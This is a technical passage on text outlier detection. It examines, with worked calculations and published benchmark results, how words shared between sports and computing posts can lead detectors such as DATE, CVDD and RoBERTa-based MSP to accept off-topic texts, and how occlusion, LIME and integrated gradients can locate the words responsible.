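Take an invented computing post of 20 tokens and a detector that accepts a text if its average is at least 0.85. Sixteen of the tokens are common words that score 0.95, and four are computing words. If the computing words are rare in the sports texts and score 0.40, the average is

$$\frac{16 \times 0.95 + 4 \times 0.40}{20} = 0.84$$

and the detector rejects the post. If the same four words occurred often in the sports texts and score 0.90, the average is 0.94 and the detector accepts it.

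The table shows some cases in between.

| Common words (0.95) | Familiar computing words (0.90) | Unfamiliar computing words (0.40) | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 4 | 0.840 | reject |
| 16 | 1 | 3 | 0.865 | accept |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 0.940 | accept |
| 18 | 0 | 4 | 0.850 | accept |
| 36 | 0 | 4 | 0.895 | accept |

A single familiar computing word is enough to change the outcome. So are two extra common words, even if all four computing words remain unfamiliar. When the common words score 0.95 and the unfamiliar ones 0.40, the detector rejects a post only if the share of unfamiliar words exceeds

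$$\frac{0.95 - 0.85}{0.95 - 0.40} \approx 18\%$$

The risk of a mistake depends on the share of computing words in a post, not on the post's length. A post that is mostly greetings, quotations and everyday remarks has a lower share of computing words than a short technical question.

An average of 0.90 may come from 20 slightly unusual words or from 18 ordinary words and two very strange ones, and both texts fall on the same side of the threshold.

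Results from a simpler detector suggest that common words do dilute the evidence. Ruff and colleagues compared CVDD with a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which represents each training text by the average of its word embeddings and learns a boundary around those averages. When they weighted the averages by tf-idf, which gives less weight to words found in many texts, the SVM's AUROC on recreation rose from 0.732 to 0.756 with one set of embeddings and from 0.660 to 0.700 with another. On computing it hardly changed.

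### Is there a documented case?

The papers on CVDD and DATE contain no example of a sports-trained detector accepting a text because of its computing words. The calculation above illustrates what the scoring rule allows.

DATE's published examples show the opposite effect. Manolache and colleagues coloured each token by its score, so readers can see which ones lowered the average. In one example, a detector trained on AG News sports stories gave low scores to the political words in a story about the jailing of a Hong Kong democrat, and rejected the story. It also rejected a report on an airline's bankruptcy hearing.

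None of the paper's nine examples pairs a sports-trained detector with a story from the Sci/Tech class. The example closest to computing is a detector trained on business news that rejected a story about a multimedia test by Nokia and NEC. All nine examples are correct decisions. They show that unfamiliar words can lower the score enough for rejection, but not what happens when the outlier's words are familiar.

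In an experiment that bears more directly on familiarity, they mixed unlabelled outliers into the training texts, which gave the discriminator a chance to learn off-topic words as normal. The average AUROC over the AG News topics fell slowly as the share of outliers grew. With 10% outliers in the training data, DATE still scored 0.9 percentage points higher than the best earlier method trained on clean data. A modest number of off-topic texts therefore does not make a whole subject look normal. However, the experiment doesn't separate out texts with many shared words, which are the most likely to look normal after such training.

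### Language-model losses

A language model can serve as a detector without being specially designed for it. In *Self-Supervised Losses for One-Class Textual Anomaly Detection*, Mai, Davies and Griffin (2022) fine-tuned BERT on texts from the chosen topic and used its loss, or prediction error, on a new text as the outlier score. They compared three ways of computing the loss.

The first is masked language modelling, in which the program hides 15% of the tokens and measures how badly the model predicts them. The score depends partly on which tokens it hides. If it hides three of the 20 tokens in the computing post above, there is a 49% chance that it hides none of the four computing words. Those words can still affect the score, because the model uses them as context to predict the hidden tokens.

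Causal language modelling predicts each token from the ones before it. The score is the perplexity, which is high if the model found the text hard to predict:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big)$$

This is also an average, but over log probabilities. These have no lower limit, so very unlikely words have a larger effect than in DATE, where a single token can lower the score by at most $1/T$.

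Suppose the post's four computing words have a probability of 0.0001 each and its other 16 tokens have a probability of 0.1 each. The perplexity is 39.8. If the computing words are more familiar and have a probability of 0.01 each, the perplexity falls to 15.8, and a detector that rejects texts above 20 would accept the post. The plain average of the probabilities barely changes, from 0.080 to 0.082. Perplexity is much more sensitive to unfamiliar words than the plain average is, but enough common words can still keep it low. In a post with 196 tokens at 0.1 and four at 0.0001, the perplexity is only 11.5.

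The third loss, SimCSE, has the model encode each text twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and trains it to match the two versions among a batch of other texts. This loss does not break down into a score for each word, so the averaging calculation does not apply directly. Shared words may still bring the representation of a computing post closer to that of a sports post.

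Mai and colleagues tested the losses on six datasets, including 20 Newsgroups and AG News. The outliers were either texts from another class or texts from the same class with their words reordered. On outliers from another class, fine-tuned models improved the AUROC by an average of 11.6% over other methods, including CVDD and DATE. Averages of word embeddings also did reasonably well on these outliers, which suggests that much of the task depends on which words occur. Words shared between topics can mislead a detector that relies on this information.

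The shuffled texts test whether a model also uses word order. One AG News text, "voip gaining ground despite cost concerns", became "concerns voip despite cost ground gaining". Causal language modelling declined least as the task got harder. Its AUROC fell by 4% when groups of four words were shuffled instead of single words, compared with 11% for masked language modelling. Sensitivity to order might help a model detect when "drive" appears in an unfamiliar phrase. But computing posts are normally well formed, so success on scrambled headlines is weak evidence that the model would reject them.

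### Results by topic

The table gives AUROCs from 2019 and 2021. In each row, the detector trained on the named class, and the outliers came from all the other classes in the dataset. The SVM and CVDD figures are the best of several settings, excluding CVDD's hand-picked single contexts.

| Dataset and training class | One-class SVM | CVDD | DATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups: computing | 0.820 | 0.740 | 0.921 |
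| 20 Newsgroups: recreation | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.834 |
| 20 Newsgroups: science | 0.642 | 0.582 | 0.697 |
| 20 Newsgroups: miscellaneous | 0.631 | 0.757 | 0.860 |
| 20 Newsgroups: politics | 0.761 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| 20 Newsgroups: religion | 0.792 | 0.781 | 0.861 |
| AG News: business | 0.799 | 0.840 | 0.900 |
| AG News: Sci/Tech | 0.807 | 0.790 | 0.840 |
| AG News: sports | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.959 |
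| AG News: world | 0.832 | 0.796 | 0.901 |

The SVM results on 20 Newsgroups come from Ruff and colleagues. Manolache and colleagues used a lower figure for the SVM on recreation, 0.700, which makes DATE's lead there look like 13 percentage points instead of 8. DATE still had the highest AUROC in every row. The simple SVM beat CVDD in eight of the ten rows, so learned attention did not reliably improve on a plain or tf-idf-weighted average.

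Sports was the easiest AG News topic for all three detectors. Recreation, a 20 Newsgroups class, was harder, but several differences could explain this. Even the largest 20 Newsgroups class has less than a tenth as many training texts as an AG News topic, news summaries are more uniform than Usenet posts, and recreation combines sport with vehicles. We therefore can't tell from the gap how much of the difficulty comes from shared words. The figures also don't isolate computing, which is one of the five outlier classes for recreation and part of one of the three for AG News sports.

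For AG News sports, DATE had an AUPR of 0.985 with outliers as the positive class but 0.888 with sports as the positive class. The second figure is more relevant here because precision in that case is the share of accepted texts that are about sport. The test contained three outliers for every sports text, so accepting even a small fraction of the outliers could noticeably reduce that share.

### Does pretraining make outliers look normal?

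Manolache and colleagues trained DATE from scratch, without starting from a language model pretrained on other texts. They argued that pretraining would give the detector unwanted information about the outliers and lead it to treat them as normal. The concern makes sense for a score based on prediction. A model pretrained on varied text assigns a high probability to "drive" after "disk" even if no sports text contained the phrase, so it may give a computing post a lower anomaly score than it should.

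Later results are evidence against avoiding pretraining as a general rule. Mai and colleagues' fine-tuned models all started from a pretrained BERT and did better than DATE on average. They also did better than the pretrained model without fine-tuning. This suggests that broad knowledge does less harm once the model has adapted to the chosen topic.

*Text-ADBench* (2025) is consistent with this. It evaluates two-stage detectors, in which a pretrained model turns each text into an embedding and a general-purpose outlier detector scores that embedding. On every dataset, the two best results came from embeddings produced by large language models, rather than from GloVe (one of the sets of word embeddings used with CVDD) or BERT.

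Neither study isolates the effect of pretraining. BERT is a larger network than DATE's, and Mai and colleagues trained it on different tasks, so its size or those tasks could also explain the improvement. The embeddings in *Text-ADBench* all come from pretrained models, so the benchmark only compares kinds of pretraining. DATE beat CVDD on every topic, even though CVDD used pretrained embeddings. The evidence suggests that pretraining helps average performance, but the original concern could still hold for a computing post full of words that also occur in sports texts.

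A detector's average score on a benchmark may also be a poor measure of how it handles such posts. Bejan and colleagues criticise the usual way of making an outlier test from a labelled collection, which is to treat one class as normal and the others as outliers. Models may become good at detecting these particular outliers but fail on subtler ones, so the researchers' benchmark adds tests of grammar, metaphor and style.

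*TAD-Bench* (2025), another benchmark of embedding-based detectors, found that they performed well on spam but had mixed results on fake news. It attributes the success on spam to surface patterns in the language. A computing post with many sports words probably lacks such obvious patterns.

More recent work scores individual tokens and then combines the scores, as DATE does. *SIM* (Yan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is meant to show users which part of a text is abnormal as well as whether the text is an outlier. *DiFA* (2026) combines two scores for each token, because a score based on form and local structure can miss a word that looks normal but does not fit the meaning of the text around it. For a sports-trained detector, "drive" in a post about a broken disk may be the reverse case, because the word fits the text around it but that text is not about sport.

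## How often do sports classifiers accept computing texts?

The one-class results group computing posts with other outliers, but two studies of ordinary classifiers report them separately. After training on sports groups, a small neural network in one study was only somewhat better than guessing at telling computing posts from sports posts, while a larger pretrained model in the other distinguished them well. Computing posts were no harder to reject than political ones in either study.

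### Results on 20 Newsgroups

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a linear classifier on 15 newsgroups and held out five. The classifier, which represented each word by 30 numbers, mislabelled only 7.3% of new posts from the 15 training groups. On average, it was more confident about posts from the held-out groups (a top probability of 65%) than about the posts it mislabelled from the training groups (53%). MSP was also better at detecting those mislabelled posts (an AUROC of 0.89) than at detecting posts from the held-out groups (0.75).

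Similar tests on Reuters news stories gave AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.95 for held-out subjects, so detecting them was harder in the newsgroups. But the newsgroup figure pools five groups, so it doesn't show how often sports classifiers accept computing texts.

Rawat and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each of three domains (sports, computing and politics) and tested it on the other two. Each classifier was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text one word at a time, and started from pretrained word embeddings. Baran and colleagues later used the same three domains with RoBERTa. The table gives both papers' results for MSP alone, without the remedies they test.

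| Training domain | Outliers | LSTM: AUROC | LSTM: FPR@90 | RoBERTa: AUROC | RoBERTa: FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | Computing | 0.63 | 71% | 0.957 | 27.9% |
| Sports | Politics | 0.61 | 76% | 0.953 | 30.5% |
| Computing | Sports | 0.62 | 72% | 0.898 | 61.4% |
| Computing | Politics | 0.63 | 72% | 0.915 | 55.9% |
| Politics | Computing | 0.67 | 61% | 0.944 | 38.4% |
| Politics | Sports | 0.67 | 63% | 0.914 | 55.8% |

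FPR@90 treats outliers as the positive class, so the 71% in the top row is the share of sports posts the system would reject to catch 90% of the computing posts. With 1,000 posts of each kind, it would keep 290 sports posts and still accept 100 computing posts.

In Baran and colleagues' test, a threshold that accepts 95% of sports posts probably also accepts about 28% of computing posts, or roughly 407 of the 1,460 in the test set. This is the most direct estimate of how often a sports classifier makes this error, although the standard deviation over five training runs was 6.6 percentage points. It assumes that their FPR@95 treats sports posts as the positive class, which is likely because their AUPR does so and their score measures confidence that a text belongs to the training domain. If FPR@95 instead treats outliers as positive, the 28% is the share of sports posts wrongly rejected.

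The LSTM was also less accurate on sports posts, putting 73% of new ones in the right group, compared with 97.5% for RoBERTa. This probably explains part of the gap, because when a classifier gives many sports posts low confidence scores, computing posts can't score much lower. Accuracy can't explain all of it, since Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier was about 93% accurate but had an AUROC of only 0.75. Their outliers may have been harder to detect, because they chose the task to test subjects similar to those in the training data.

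Two of the four groups in the "sports" domain are about vehicles, and people may mention a drive, a crash or a loose wire when writing about either cars or computers. A classifier for baseball and hockey alone could accept more or fewer computing texts.

### Are computing posts a special case?

Neither sports classifier accepted computing posts more readily than political ones. Such a difference might be expected if words shared by sport and computing caused many of these errors. The LSTM's AUROC was 0.63 on computing posts and 0.61 on political posts. RoBERTa's was 0.957 and 0.953, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs on computing posts.

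Rawat and colleagues also report the sports classifier's expected calibration error, which may support the same conclusion. This is the average gap between a classifier's top probability and the share of its labels that are correct. It was 0.73 whether the outliers were computing or politics posts. They don't specify which posts this covers, but a gap this large would be surprising for sports posts, most of which got the right label. If it covers only the outliers, whose labels are all wrong, the gap equals the average top probability. The classifier would then have been equally confident about computing and politics, with an average top probability of 73% for both, compared with 25% for an even spread over four classes.

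The LSTM's low scores therefore seem to come from weak rejection of off-topic texts in general, not from a special effect of computing words. A test with much more distant outliers also fits this explanation. pytorch-ood's *Newsgroups 20*, a page of benchmark results for a software library, gives results for a GRU, a network similar to an LSTM, trained on all 20 groups. The outliers came from other sources, including news stories and image captions, yet MSP's average AUROC was only 0.80.

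Political posts are an imperfect comparison, however. They may share different words with sport, such as "win", "race" and "run". They are also longer, averaging 407 words in Baran and colleagues' data, compared with 219 for computing posts.

An overall AUROC can also hide a small group of badly misjudged posts, because it is an average over all outliers. Suppose that 10% of computing posts contain misleading sports words and have an AUROC of 0.30, while the other 90% have an AUROC of 0.667. The total is

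$$0.1 \times 0.30 + 0.9 \times 0.667 \approx 0.63$$

which matches the LSTM's result. The same total could come from computing posts that are all equally hard to reject. Only evidence about individual words or posts can distinguish the two cases.

RoBERTa was better at rejecting computing posts after training on sports (0.957) than at rejecting sports posts after training on computing (0.898). Vocabulary could explain the difference, but the five computing groups are also harder to tell apart. RoBERTa's accuracy on them was 89.2%, so it was probably less confident about genuine computing posts. The scikit-learn documentation describes a similar asymmetry between two known groups, where a classifier sometimes labelled space posts as computer graphics but rarely did the reverse. It suggests that space may have the more specific vocabulary, but says that checking this would require reading the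 misclassified posts.

Baran and colleagues trained RoBERTa on news headlines from seven categories, then made nonsense headlines by drawing words at random from all the headlines in a category. MSP barely distinguished these from real headlines, with an AUROC of 0.590. The researchers concluded that such models still tend to behave like bag-of-words classifiers, even though they can use context.

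A classifier can thus accept meaningless text if it contains the right vocabulary. But every word in this experiment came from a known category, whereas a computing post may contain only a few sports words. For headlines from ten held-out categories, by contrast, the nonsense versions were easier to reject than the real ones (0.805 against 0.742). This may be because a real headline combines several words from the same story, and drawing words at random breaks up those combinations.

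### Addresses, headers and labels

The truck-springs post that a computing classifier accepted shows that misleading words can come from something other than a post's subject. After looking at the text, Rawat and colleagues suspected the words "apple" and ".com", which both come from the e-mail address of someone the writer was quoting. The line introducing the quotation takes up 12 of the 35 words in the processed text, and "apple com" occurs twice in it.

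The explanation is plausible, but the paper reports no test with those words removed. "Hard" and "tools" occur in the same post and may be common in computing posts too. Plain MSP gave the post 0.65, so the score of 0.98 also depended on how the researchers trained the final classifier.

E-mail addresses affect ordinary classification as well. scikit-learn's example trains a linear classifier on posts from four groups: atheism, religion, computer graphics and space. When the posts were unedited, "caltech" was among the five most influential words for atheism, because replies quoted the address of a writer at the California Institute of Technology. "University" was on the list for graphics and "com" on the one for religion. All three disappeared after the program removed headers, signatures and quotations.

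*ENH Add filters on newsgroup text*, a note on a change to scikit-learn's code, reports that many classifiers rely heavily on "nntp", "posting" and "host", because a header line containing these words is more common in some groups than in others. If this line were more common in hockey posts than in baseball posts, a classifier would be more likely to label a computing post containing it as hockey.

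Such artefacts can also make a detector look better than it is. A signature in dozens of hockey posts raises the classifier's confidence in every new post by the same writer. This widens the confidence gap between sports and computing posts in the test, but wouldn't help with sports posts by new writers.

In published results, classifiers do worse when headers, signatures and quotations are removed from the posts. scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* reports that a classifier's F-score, which combines precision and recall, fell to 0.773 when this material was removed from the test posts, and fell further when it was also removed from the training posts. In the example with four groups, eight kinds of classifier were only 70% to 78% accurate on the cleaned posts. Some of the errors occurred because two of those groups, atheism and religion, are close in subject.

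These figures concern known groups and don't show whether cleaning raises or lowers false acceptance. *PnPOOD*'s truck-springs text still includes the line introducing the quotation, so Rawat and colleagues had not removed all such material. Baran and colleagues mention no such cleaning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression* (2024) removes headers, signatures and quotations before its outlier tests, but it treats all the groups outside the training set as outliers together. Its results therefore would not show whether cleaning changes how often sports classifiers accept computing texts.

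The labels may also cause errors, because they record which group someone sent a post to rather than an annotator's judgment of its topic. A question about baseball statistics software counts as baseball if its writer sent it to the baseball group, even if most of it concerns the software. Such posts make the topics overlap more than the labels show.

Cross-posting, which affects about 4% of the collection, probably matters less. If 4% of the computing outliers had also been posted to a sports group, and each scored higher than every sports post, removing them would raise the LSTM's AUROC only from 0.63 to about 0.66. The actual effect is likely smaller, since a post about a graphics card is more likely to go to a second computing group than to a hockey group.

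### Newer embeddings and a group with mixed subjects

*Text-ADBench* more recently tested detectors on the same collection. It trained them on 19 of the groups and counted posts from the remaining one, which carried items for sale, as outliers. The benchmark compared 33 embeddings, most of them from large language models, and averaged the AUROC over ten detectors. The best embedding reached 0.720 and the worst 0.466, which is worse than guessing. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached 0.518, less than the 0.563 for the much older GloVe.

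The same detectors did far better on Wikipedia entries. In five tests, each treating one category as normal and four others as outliers, the best average AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. Newer embeddings can therefore work well when the subjects are distinct, but they did not make the for-sale posts easy to detect.

Shared vocabulary may be one reason. People use this group to advertise computer parts, cars and other things that the remaining groups discuss, and an advertisement for a disk drive differs from a question about one mainly in its purpose. Rawat and colleagues left the group out of their own tests because it contains posts from other domains.

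But the 19 normal groups also cover subjects from hockey to religion, which leaves few topics that would look unusual. The benchmark doesn't separate this effect from that of shared words. Its averages include weak detectors, so a well-chosen detector could do better. The study is recent, but its embedding models date from 2024 or earlier, so we can learn little from it about how current language models would handle a sports and computing pair.

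### Counting the shared words

One way to measure overlap is to count how many of a computing post's tokens carry weight in the sports classifier. With several sports classes, what matters is how differently a word affects their logits. For a bag-of-words classifier, the word's range is

$$r_w = \max_k \theta_{w,k} - \min_k \theta_{w,k}$$

and the overlap of a post with $T$ tokens is the share of tokens whose range exceeds some small value $\tau$:

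$$O(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[r_{w_i} > \tau\big]$$

In the invented post about the power surge, "hit", "drive" and "run" are three of 11 words, so the overlap is 27%. This figure does not show whether the words raise or lower the probability of baseball. Adding "the net" increased the number of weighted words but lowered that probability. A useful measurement would therefore report both the share of words and the combined effect of their weights.

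With two classes, the combined effect is easy to calculate for a whole collection. If $\bar{n}_w$ is the average number of times a word occurs in a computing post, the average log-odds of those posts are

$$b + \sum_w \bar{n}_w\,\theta_w$$

Each word's contribution is its weight multiplied by its average count. The scikit-learn example ranks words by a similar product, but uses their average frequency in the training texts. Averaging over computing posts instead would show which words push those posts most towards one of the sports.

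A frequent word can raise the average log-odds more than a rarer word with a larger weight. If "hit" has a weight of 1.4 and occurs once in every 50 computing posts, it adds 0.028 to the average. If "run" has a weight of 0.9 and occurs once in every five posts, it adds 0.18. "Hit" could still change how an individual post is classified.

Moon and colleagues counted keywords in Amazon reviews. A similar count for sports and computing would also need to be compared with the classifier's scores. If accepted computing posts contained more words weighted toward sports than rejected posts of similar length, shared vocabulary would be a more likely cause of the errors. Repeating the count on political posts would show whether computing is unusual.

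The method works directly only for classifiers that give each word a fixed weight, and RoBERTa does not do this. One could take the weights from a bag-of-words classifier trained on the same posts, but a word with a large weight in that classifier may have little effect on RoBERTa's score.

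## How can one find the words responsible?

Nobody can look up which words led a model such as RoBERTa to accept a computing post, so the evidence has to come from changing the text and observing how the classifier responds. The same is true of a bag-of-words classifier with hundreds of weights, because a post may contain several sports words and still pass the threshold if any one of them is removed.

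### A procedure in five steps

1. Run the classifier on texts known to be off-topic and collect the ones it accepts.
2. Rank the words in each accepted text by their influence on the score.
3. Delete the top words, or replace them with neutral ones, and score the text again.
4. Count how often those words occur in each class of the training data.
5. Insert the words into off-topic texts that the classifier rejected, and see whether it now accepts them.

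The bag-of-words classifier accepted the invented post "A power surge hit my drive and now nothing will run" as baseball with a probability of 0.948, above the threshold of 0.9. "Hit" ranks first among the post's words because it has the largest weight. Deleting it lowers the probability to 0.818, so the classifier rejects the post. The training counts would show that "hit" is more common in baseball posts than in hockey posts, which explains its weight. If another computing post had a probability of 0.731, adding "hit" would raise it to 0.917 and cause a second false acceptance.

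Only the third and fifth steps test whether a word causes the classifier to accept a text, because they change the words and check the result. The counts describe the training data, and a skew in that data may not affect the classifier. A ranking is a hypothesis about one text, and another method may rank the words differently. Some ranking methods also delete words, so they already include part of the test. Deletion shows whether the post still passes without the word, while insertion shows whether the word has the same effect in other texts. For example, "hit" might affect a contextual model's decision only when it occurs near "run".

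An edit can also change the score by making the text unlike the training data. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) warn that the score of an altered image may drop because the network saw nothing like it in training. They consider this less of a problem for linear and logistic models. It is a problem for outlier detection, because the deletion test looks for a drop in the score. One safeguard is to delete other words of similar frequency and compare the drops. Another is to replace "hit" with "damaged", which keeps the sentence readable. The insertion test needs a similar comparison with a neutral word.

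### Occlusion: deleting one word at a time

The simplest way to rank words is occlusion, which removes each word in turn and records the change in the score $s$:

$$\Delta_i = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$. A text of 200 words needs 201 runs of the classifier.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied this idea to film reviews in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They measured how much the loss on the correct label $c$ changed, relative to its original size, and averaged the result over the set $E$ of test texts that contained the word:

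$$I(w) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \frac{S(e,c,\neg w) - S(e,c)}{S(e,c)}, \qquad S(e,c) = -\log P(c \mid e)$$

A positive value means that the model does worse without the word. A negative value means that it does better, so the word was misleading it. The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but the results follow the convention described here.

The most misleading words in film reviews resemble the shared words in computing posts. "Skip" scored −0.83 in a favourable review that advised readers to skip work to see the film, and "bonehead" scored −0.82 in praise for "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Both words usually signal a bad review, and the model seems to have given them their usual weight even though they meant something else here.

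An accepted outlier has no correct label on the list, so occlusion needs a different target, such as MSP. Occlusion also fails when a text contains more evidence than the classifier needs. For example, if a reply quotes the power-surge sentence and repeats it, the probability of baseball is 0.997. Deleting one "hit" lowers it to 0.988, and deleting both lowers it to 0.953, still above the threshold, so each word looks unimportant on its own even though together the words account for the whole error.

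Li, Monroe and Jurafsky also trained a program to search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision. In the doubled post, this set consists of both instances of "hit" and one of "run". In the original post, removing either "hit" or "run" alone is enough, so the smallest set need not be unique.

### LIME: deleting many words at random

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes several words at once. It works with any classifier, because it only needs the classifier's outputs:

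1. Represent the text as a list of the words it contains.
2. Create thousands of variants, each with a random selection of those words missing.
3. Run the classifier on every variant.
4. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, giving more weight to variants close to the original.
5. Report the weights of the linear model as the explanation.

For a variant $z$ whose remaining words form the list $z'$, the linear model is $g(z') = w \cdot z'$. LIME chooses the weights $w$ to minimise

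$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where $f$ is the classifier's probability for one class, $D$ is the distance between the variant and the original text, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. At most $K$ words may have a weight other than zero, so that the explanation stays short.

In the best-known example, a classifier trained on two of the 20 newsgroups told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the influential words, none of which relates to religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues found that even with the headers removed, the classifier relied on the names of frequent writers.

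A test on 819 web pages per subject confirmed the problem. The original classifier got only 57.3% of the pages right, while one trained on posts with many of the misleading words removed got 69.0%. On held-out newsgroup posts, the original did better, with 94.0% against 88.6%. Choosing by accuracy on held-out posts would therefore have selected the classifier that did worse on the web pages. All the pages belonged to known subjects, so the test does not show whether either classifier would reject a text on another subject.

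LIME removes several words together, which helps where occlusion fails. In a test on classifiers that used at most ten words per text, LIME found over 90% of those words on average, for both logistic regression and decision trees. A method that deleted one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because deleting a single word often left the prediction unchanged. LIME also removes every copy of a word at once, which solves part of the problem in the doubled post.

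However, a linear model cannot represent the effect of two words that matter only in combination, and a list of words leaves out their order. If "disk drive" has a different effect from "drive" alone, a single weight for "drive" describes neither case well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how closely the linear model fits the variants and reporting the result with the explanation.

The variants are random, so a second run may also give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that LIME has sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. It makes sense to run LIME several times and keep only the words that consistently rank near the top. Many of the variants are also unnatural texts, so the warning about deletion applies here too.

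### Integrated gradients: adding up small changes

A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly, so it fails as a measure of influence when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output isn't 0. A confident classifier has the same problem, because the gradient of $\sigma(t)$ is $p(1-p)$, which is only 0.003 at a probability of 0.997.

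Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of evidence. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, the inputs are the numbers in the word embeddings, and the baseline can be an embedding of zeros. A word's share is the sum of the values for all the numbers in its embedding. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough.

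The shares have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The table compares occlusion and integrated gradients on the power-surge post. Both are applied to the bag-of-words classifier, so the inputs are word counts and the baseline is an empty text. The classifier gives the empty text a probability of 0.5.

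| Word | Weight in the log-odds | Drop in probability when deleted | Integrated-gradients share |
|---|---|---|---|
| hit | 1.4 | 0.130 | 0.216 |
| run | 0.9 | 0.067 | 0.139 |
| drive | 0.6 | 0.039 | 0.093 |
| Total | 2.9 | 0.236 | 0.448 |

The shares add up to the full rise from 0.5 to 0.948, while the drops add up to only about half of it. In the doubled post, the two instances of "hit" have a combined share of 0.240, even though deleting one changes the probability by only 0.009. Both methods rank the three words in the same order here because the log-odds are a simple sum, but their rankings can differ with a contextual model.

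The result also depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, but a two-class MSP can't fall below 0.5, so part of the score always remains unexplained. If a contextual classifier gave the zero embedding a probability of 0.8, the shares would explain only the rise from 0.8 to the text's score.

Integrated gradients satisfies several axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues regard as desirable, such as giving no credit to an input that doesn't affect the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proofs singling out this method fix the class of methods and the path in advance, and a different choice can give a different answer. In an example from the original paper, the output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input,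 while the Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two methods somewhat subjective. If two words raise the score only when they occur together, the way credit is divided between them is therefore partly a convention, and deleting each word is more informative.

### Explaining the label or the acceptance

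These methods explain whichever number the user chooses. Software for explaining classifiers often uses the logit or probability of the predicted class, but the decision to accept a text depends on the outlier score, which different words can affect most.

Suppose again that "team" adds 3.0 to both logits, which leaves the MSP unchanged, while "hit" adds 1.6 to the baseball logit and 0.2 to the hockey logit. An explanation of the baseball logit puts "team" first, with 3.0 against 1.6. Integrated gradients is linear, so its shares for the difference between the logits are simply the differences between its shares:

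$$\text{IG}_i(z_{\text{baseball}} - z_{\text{hockey}}) = \text{IG}_i(z_{\text{baseball}}) - \text{IG}_i(z_{\text{hockey}})$$

For the log-odds, "hit" gets 1.4 and "team" gets zero. "Team" would again matter most for a score that rises when both logits rise, such as the energy score.

Using the probability of the predicted class doesn't always solve this, even though it equals the MSP for the original text. For example, a computing post might contain baseball words that add 5.0 to the log-odds of baseball over hockey, and hockey words that subtract 2.5. The classifier labels the post baseball with a probability of 0.924 and accepts it. Removing the baseball words lowers the log-odds to −2.5 and the probability of baseball to 0.076. But the probability of hockey rises to 0.924, so the classifier still accepts the post and only the label changes.

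The ranking should therefore use the same score as the rejection rule. This is easiest for a detector such as DATE, whose score is already an average over tokens.

### A novelty score for words

The methods so far explain one text at a time. In *Word-level Human Interpretable Scoring Mechanism for Novel Text Detection Using Tsetlin Machines*, Bhattarai, Granmo and Jiao (2021) compare whole groups of texts. A Tsetlin machine is a classifier that learns rules such as "the text contains 'cricket' and 'six'", each of which votes for or against a class. The researchers train one to separate known texts from novel ones, then sort the words in its rules into two lists, one of evidence for the known class and one of evidence for the novel class. If a rule requires a word to be absent, that word goes in the opposite list.

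The novelty score of a word is the ratio of its relative frequencies in the two lists:

$$\text{Score}(w) = \frac{F_N(w) / \sum_v F_N(v)}{F_K(w) / \sum_v F_K(v)}$$

$F_N(w)$ and $F_K(w)$ are the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the novel and known lists. A count of zero becomes 1 to avoid dividing by zero. The score is above 1 for words typical of the new topic and below 1 for words typical of the known topics.

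The paper illustrates the calculation with cricket as the known topic and rugby as the novel one. Eight short rules supply 14 words for the known list and 13 for the novel list. "Rugby" occurs four times in the novel list and never in the known one, so its score is $(4/13)/(1/14)$, or 4.31, though the paper gives 4.651. The table gives the other scores.

| Word | Count in known list | Count in novel list | Recomputed score | Printed score |
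|---|---|---|---|---|
| rugby | 0 | 4 | 4.31 | 4.651 |
| old | 0 | 2 | 2.15 | 2.31 |
| won, match | 1 | 2 | 2.15 | 2.169 |
| despite | 0 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| England, ball | 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.070 |
| hit | 2 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.535 |
| cricket, six | 4 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.271 |

The printed scores for "rugby", "old" and "despite" are too high. They match a frequency of 1/15 for a word missing from the known list, but the paper's text uses 1/14. The other differences come from rounding. None of these differences changes which words look novel.

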